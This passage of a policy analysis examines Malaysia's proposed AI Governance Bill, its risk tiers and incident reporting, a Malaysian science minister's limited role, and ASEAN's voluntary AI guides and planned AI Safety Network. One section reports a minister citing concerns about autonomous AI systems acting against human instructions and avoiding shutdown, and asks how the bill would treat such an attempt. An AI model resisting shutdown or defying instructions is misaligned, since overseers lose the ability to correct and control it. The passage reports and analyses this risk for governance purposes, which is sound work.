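The law would apply to AI systems that companies sell, develop or use in Malaysia, and to systems that a Malaysian organisation uses from servers abroad. Personal use and systems solely for national defence or security would be exempt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the Bill would regulate two groups:

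- **Developers** shape what a system can do, for example by training a model, adapting it or building it into a larger product.
- **Deployers** decide whether, where and how to use the system in practice.

An organisation can be both a deployer and a developer. For example, a bank that buys a loan-screening tool is a deployer, and it may also become a developer if it modifies the tool.

The NAIO lists four basic harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of constitutional liberties, and breach of any written law. It then sorts systems into three tiers:

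| Tier | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Those that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm | Ban |
| High risk | Those that create a risk of harm without any such intent | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| Low risk | Those with no foreseeable material harm | Regard for the basic principles, with lighter compliance |

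The Bill's top tier is narrower than that of MOSTI's AIGE guidelines, which treat social scoring as unacceptable whatever the motive. Under the Bill, a government agency or company that introduced social scoring with good intentions would avoid the ban. The middle tier could be very large, because many ordinary products create some risk of injury or of breaking some law. Its size will depend largely on how the regulator applies the paper's other tests, which are the likelihood, severity, scale, duration and reversibility of the harm.

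Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses. Reports would describe the incident, the foreseeable harm, the cause where applicable and the steps taken in response. The public could also complain through official channels, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). A rejected loan applicant could complain this way, but would have to show that the rejection counted as a harm under the law.

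A new Central AI Authority would maintain the risk framework, investigate incidents, issue directions to reduce risk, and help organisations comply. It could delegate powers to existing sector regulators to use their expertise, but Access Partnership warns that this could also produce inconsistent obligations across industries. The Authority or the sector regulators would also run "sandboxes", where start-ups could test systems under supervision without immediately having to follow all the rules. This provision most directly addresses Chang's concern about start-ups.

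Penalties are the largest gap. Neither law firm reports any fine or prison term in the consultation paper. Gobind said in February that the authorities could take enforcement action over negligence where people use AI systems for fraud or the systems threaten national security. His deputy, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, had promised a "statutory duty of care" for those who develop and implement AI, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026). The law firms' summaries do not use that phrase and instead describe a duty to have "due regard" to five principles, which sounds weaker. Without penalties, it is hard to judge how much either duty would change companies' behaviour.

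### Which AIGE principles would become binding

"Due regard" means actively applying the principles in proportion to a system's nature, context and potential impact. The five principles in the Bill cover most of the AIGE's seven, but not all:

| AIGE principle | Closest principle in the Bill | What would become binding |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Data governance, in part | Responsible management of data, with no separate duty to be fair |
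| Reliability, safety and control | Safety and security; human dignity | Acting on risks in advance, and keeping important decisions open to human review |
| Privacy and security | Data governance; safety and security | Lawful and secure handling of data |
| Inclusiveness | None | Nothing specific |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Appropriate explanation of systems with material effects |
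| Accountability | Accountability | A traceable person or organisation responsible for the system |
| Human benefit and happiness | Human dignity, in part | Protection of human agency, with no duty to benefit people |

Accountability carries over most directly. Gobind reasons that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must rest with the people and organisations behind it, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026). Fairness, the principle that matters most to someone rejected by a bank's software, is weakened the most.

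The government's drafts reflect Chang's 2023 proposals less than they reflect the AIGE. *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (The Star, 2026) reports that Gobind presents the Bill as a "preventive layer" against deepfakes, but neither law firm lists a duty to label AI-generated content. When an MP asked about compulsory watermarks in November 2025, Gobind did not commit to them in his reported answer. The closest match to Chang's "severe penalties" is in a separate cybercrime bill, which would make it an offence to transmit AI-generated or manipulated content to commit or facilitate a crime, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). This offence is narrower than punishing falsehoods in general, and probably safer for free expression.

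### Chatbots, loss of control and the safety institute

Since the consultation, the Digital Ministry has described more specific uses for the law. Gobind said in The Star's *Gobind* (2026) that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. Developers of chatbots for children would have to assess risks regularly and filter harmful content, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). In November, Gobind told Parliament that the government was also working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk AI, and gave children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions as one example.

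Gobind has also addressed the risk of autonomous AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, which Chang has not done. On 28 October 2026, while closing a budget debate in the Dewan Rakyat, he said the government recognised this risk. He cited reports by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and said the risk called for stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026).

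The consultation proposals could apply to such a system, though the summaries do not discuss the case. Its developer presumably would not intend harm, so the system would fall into the high-risk tier and need human oversight and monitoring. An attempt to avoid shutdown could count as a reportable incident even if someone stopped it in time. But reporting depends on the company noticing the attempt, and most of the strongest models come from foreign companies. The law would cover those models once they were sold or used in Malaysia, after their developers had made the riskiest decisions about training.

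The government's technical response is a planned Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which would be part of AI Malaysia. The institute would research and test for AI safety risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). In November 2025, Sinar Project, a Malaysian civil-society group, called for an independent AI safety oversight body, a public register of AI systems and a way to track complaints (Sinar Project, 2025). The institute could supply the expertise for oversight, but it would answer to a ministry that also wants Malaysia to adopt AI quickly.

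## Chang's part in ASEAN coordination on AI

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a bloc of eleven states that Malaysia chaired in 2025, deals with AI in two separate sets of ministerial meetings. The digital ministers, including Gobind for Malaysia, produce its AI governance guides, which are voluntary. Chang attends the science ministers' meeting, the ASEAN Ministerial Meeting on Science, Technology and Innovation (AMMSTI), which mostly promotes research, skills and shared facilities.

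The digital ministers lead ASEAN's coordination on AI. At their January 2026 meeting in Hanoi, they described their senior officials as "the lead ASEAN sectoral body coordinating and advising on AI matters", according to ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026). A working group on AI governance supports those officials. The digital ministers also met American officials for the first US–ASEAN ministerial meeting on AI, according to CAND's *US, ASEAN hold first ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence*.

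Malaysia has had a separate digital minister since December 2023, so Chang does not have a seat at both the digital and the science ministers' meetings. Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology covers both. Its minister chaired the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi, and a deputy minister attended the science ministers' meeting that June.

### What the science ministers have done

In June 2024, the science ministers met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, with AI as their theme. They adopted a statement of sixteen paragraphs, ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), in which they commit or pledge to do four things:

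- share good practice and resources for lifelong learning about AI
- work together on standards and protocols for data governance and protection
- build partnerships for research and innovation in AI
- uphold ethical principles such as transparency, fairness, accountability and respect for human rights

The ministers set no deadlines or budget, so it would be hard to show that a member had broken any of these promises. About six of the statement's sixteen paragraphs concern governance, and two of those only praise the digital ministers' guide and note their working group. The rest of the statement covers economic benefits, skills, computing infrastructure, language models for local languages and joint research.

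It is unclear whether Chang attended, because members sent "ministers or their representatives", according to The Star's *Asean ministers meet in Cambodia to enhance cooperation in science, technology, innovation* (2024). Even if Chang attended, the statement was collective, and there is no public record of what Malaysia contributed.

Chang's plans for Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair are better documented, and they were about start-ups. In an interview published on 20 March 2025, he told TechNode Global that MOSTI would lead ASEAN's start-up initiatives. The main one was Startup ASEAN, an online directory of start-ups and investors that a MOSTI agency had launched in December 2024. Malaysia was also discussing competitions and accelerator programmes with South Korea, China and India. AI came up once, in a list of industries for a new economic zone in Johor and Singapore. Chang said nothing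 about AI governance in the published excerpts, although ASEAN's digital ministers had approved two documents on it two months earlier.

Around the end of the year, Chang told TechNode Global that more than 10,000 start-ups had joined regional platforms. But joining a directory is easy, and he gave no figure for the investments or partnerships that followed.

Laksana Tri Handoko, the head of Indonesia's national research agency, chaired the ASEAN science ministers' meeting in Jakarta on 20 June 2025, according to ASEAN (2025). Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year, but the science ministers rotate their chair separately, so Chang did not lead them.

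Chang came closest to AI governance at a three-day economic forum in Ho Chi Minh City in November 2025. He conveyed Malaysia's commitment to work with other ASEAN members on "policy coordination" and the regional digital ecosystem, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Affirms Commitment To Strengthen Regional Cooperation, Enhance Digital Ecosystem* (2025). He also spoke to young people about AI for regional innovation, gave a speech on hydrogen, and delivered a keynote on digital transformation that covered governance, ethical AI adoption, talent and economic innovation.

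Governance therefore made up about half of the keynote's subject matter, at least in MOSTI's summary. The summary contains no specific proposal and doesn't mention the regional AI safety network that ASEAN's leaders had agreed to create a month earlier. Chang's evidence of Malaysia's progress was the national roadmap, which was about to expire.

Chang's reported remarks at the next AMMSTI, in Vientiane on 26 June 2026, no longer mentioned governance. He called for a more integrated approach to science and innovation to address problems such as food security, public health and the energy transition. Bernama's *ASEAN Needs To Move Towards More Integrated STI Ecosystem* (2026) lists AI only as one of five fields for possible cooperation in his talks with Singapore, Brunei and Thailand, alongside semiconductors, biotechnology, space and nuclear technology.

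The ministers' joint statement had a similar balance. AI features in ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) from Vientiane as something to fund and use:

- a regional programme on AI in health
- a $1.2 million call for research proposals on AI and regional competitiveness
- a supercomputer in Indonesia, built with South Korea, that all members can share

There is no item on AI governance. The Philippines, not Malaysia, led the health programme, according to *Promoting ASEAN cooperation in science, technology, and innovation* from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology.

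### The digital ministers' guides

ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024, seven months before MOSTI launched the AIGE. The guide is for organisations that develop or deploy "traditional" rather than generative AI for commercial and other non-military purposes. It covers a company's internal oversight, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of a system throughout its life, and communication with the people it affects.

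The guide ties human involvement to risk. An organisation first assesses the harm a system could do, then decides whether a person should make each decision, a person should supervise and step in when necessary, or the system should run alone. The guide includes a template for this assessment, so it is more practical here than the AIGE, in which MOSTI largely left the method to the reader.

Singapore probably influenced the guide more than Malaysia did. The guide cites Singapore's AI governance framework as one of its models, and Singapore chaired the ASEAN digital ministers' meeting until January 2025, according to *Singapore Concludes Fruitful Chairmanship of the ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting*, published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI.

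In January 2025 ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described both as practical tools for member states (Kao (2025), in *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). The original guide had already recommended guidance on distinguishing AI-generated content from authentic material. The same concern led Chang to propose compulsory labels in 2023. ASEAN added generative AI to its guidance in less than a year, while MOSTI left the subject for a second edition of the AIGE.

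The Digital Ministry hosted ASEAN's first AI summit, where Kao spoke, in Kuala Lumpur from 11 to 13 August 2025. Anwar opened it. According to ERIA (2025), a research institute that works for ASEAN governments, Gobind chaired a roundtable on responsible AI with ministers and representatives from six other member states. ERIA's account does not mention Chang, and it lists the AIGE among Malaysia's "forthcoming plans", although MOSTI had launched it eleven months earlier.

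### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The network is meant to help the digital ministers' officials and their working group by sharing expertise, training people, coordinating safety research and supporting national safeguards. Participation is voluntary, and the network's work will not bind members, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

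The ASEAN AI Safety Network was the Digital Ministry's project from the start. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the idea in January 2025, and Gobind's ministry then ran the feasibility study and consulted the other members through a centre at MyDIGITAL Corporation, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). That account does not mention MOSTI.

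The plan is for a permanent secretariat in Kuala Lumpur to run the network under a Governing Council of senior officials from ASEAN governments, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). The leaders asked ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model", but no government or donor seems to have publicly promised money. Malaysia will presumably bear some of the cost as host.

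Malaysia was due to bring a formal proposal on these arrangements to the digital ministers in January 2026. Afterwards, Gobind said the ministers had endorsed the declaration and the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The ministers' joint statement is weaker, affirming their commitment to getting the network running but recording no approval of a structure or budget.

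The launch has since slipped. In August 2025 Kao looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026, but in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 he said only that it would happen "within this year" (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). There is no clear sign that the network has since launched, published research or tested an AI system. The most concrete plan for 2026 was a promise of collaboration in the digital ministers' work programme with the World Bank.

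In both speeches, Kao also claimed a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". A voluntary network could help governments understand that risk, but it could not stop a company from building such a system, and most of the companies that might build one are outside the region.

### How the ASEAN Guide compares with the AIGE

The guide and the AIGE each have seven principles, and they largely agree:

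| ASEAN Guide | Closest AIGE principle | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | ASEAN puts more weight on explaining decisions; MOSTI adds a chance to challenge them |
| Fairness and equity | Fairness | Very little |
| Security and safety | Reliability, safety and control; privacy and security | MOSTI divides this between two principles |
| Robustness and reliability | Reliability, safety and control | ASEAN keeps reliability separate from safety |
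| Human-centricity | Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Mostly the name |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and security | ASEAN pairs privacy with data management, MOSTI with security |
| Accountability and integrity | Accountability | ASEAN adds integrity |
| No separate principle | Inclusiveness | Only MOSTI gives this a principle of its own |

MOSTI did not need to copy the ASEAN Guide for the AIGE to overlap with it. The AIGE's principles come from the 2021 roadmap, which is older than the Guide, and the AIGE and the Guide both draw on UNESCO's recommendation. The overlap helps companies that operate in several ASEAN countries, because most of what they do to follow one document will count towards following the other.

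The ASEAN Guide and the AIGE differ more in their advice than in their principles. The ASEAN Guide suggests testing for bias by checking that a system's decision would be the same in a "counterfactual world". In the simplest version, a bank would change an applicant's recorded sex from female to male and see whether the loan tool's decision changed. This test can give a different result from the AIGE's comparison of acceptance rates between groups, so a bank would learn more from using both.

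The AIGE also gives more attention to consumers, whose rights it lists, while the ASEAN Guide mainly addresses developers, deployers and policy makers.

### Chang's own share

Chang has played a small part in ASEAN's governance of AI. The Digital Ministry hosted the summit, proposed the safety network and negotiated it with the other members. Chang was one of ten ministers responsible for the 2024 science statement, and he spoke in Vietnam in favour of policy coordination. Neither seems to have changed what ASEAN's guidance requires.

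Chang can claim much more credit for the start-up programmes than for AI coordination. According to ASEAN, Secretary-General Kao praised Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship for its work on innovation and start-ups when he met Chang in Vientiane, and named two of the programmes. The published account of their conversation doesn't mention AI governance, which was another minister's job in both the Malaysian government and ASEAN.

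Chang's best opportunity will come in 2027, when Malaysia chairs AMMSTI and hosts it in June. He would be the chair if he is still minister. Singapore will chair ASEAN as a whole that year, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). The digital ministers would still lead on rules, but the science ministers have a research fund and a shared supercomputer, and Chang could propose using some of both for AI safety research. So far he has not said publicly that he intends to.

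### Are voluntary rules enough?

The main argument for voluntary rules is that ASEAN's members differ greatly. Singapore has its own language model and years of experience with AI governance, while some other members have few specialists. In Hanoi the digital ministers noted recommendations from a dialogue with industry that favoured "adaptable guidance" over "prescriptive frameworks", so that each country could choose what suited its priorities and capacity. A binding text that all eleven members had to accept might be weaker than the present guides. Voluntary guidance is also quicker to revise, as the expanded guide showed, and it leaves Malaysia free to pass a stricter law.

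Teo accepts data rules that protect privacy and national security, but warns that overly burdensome ones make it harder for small firms to expand across borders. Her economic argument is close to Chang's case for a soft approach in Malaysia. It works less well as a defence of voluntary AI rules, because eleven different national laws could burden a small firm more than one common law would.

The first argument against a voluntary guide is that it lets technology companies decide whether to follow it. Anwar said in Manila in November 2026 that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops and is governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports that Malaysia also called for regulatory safeguards in cooperation with China at the Manila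 meetings. Kao has warned that AI becomes harder to steer the longer it develops without universal rules.

ASEAN can also agree on binding rules when its members want them. It has finished negotiating a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which members planned to sign in November 2026. The agreement includes cooperation on AI but is mainly about digital trade, where each government gains access to the others' markets in return for its commitments. The benefits of AI safety rules are harder to see, so a government may be reluctant to make binding commitments on them.

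Voluntary guidance is reasonable for broad principles such as fairness, which a hospital in Laos and a bank in Singapore will apply differently, but it is poorly suited to harms that cross borders. If an AI system sold across the region fails dangerously in Thailand, the other governments need to know quickly, whether or not the company wants to tell them. Malaysia's planned AI law would require incident reports, but only for systems it covers. ASEAN's cybersecurity teams already share information on attacks through a common platform, which all the members had joined by January 2026. A similar arrangement for AI incidents would be a useful first job for the safety network, and members could later make reporting compulsory without having to agree on everything else.
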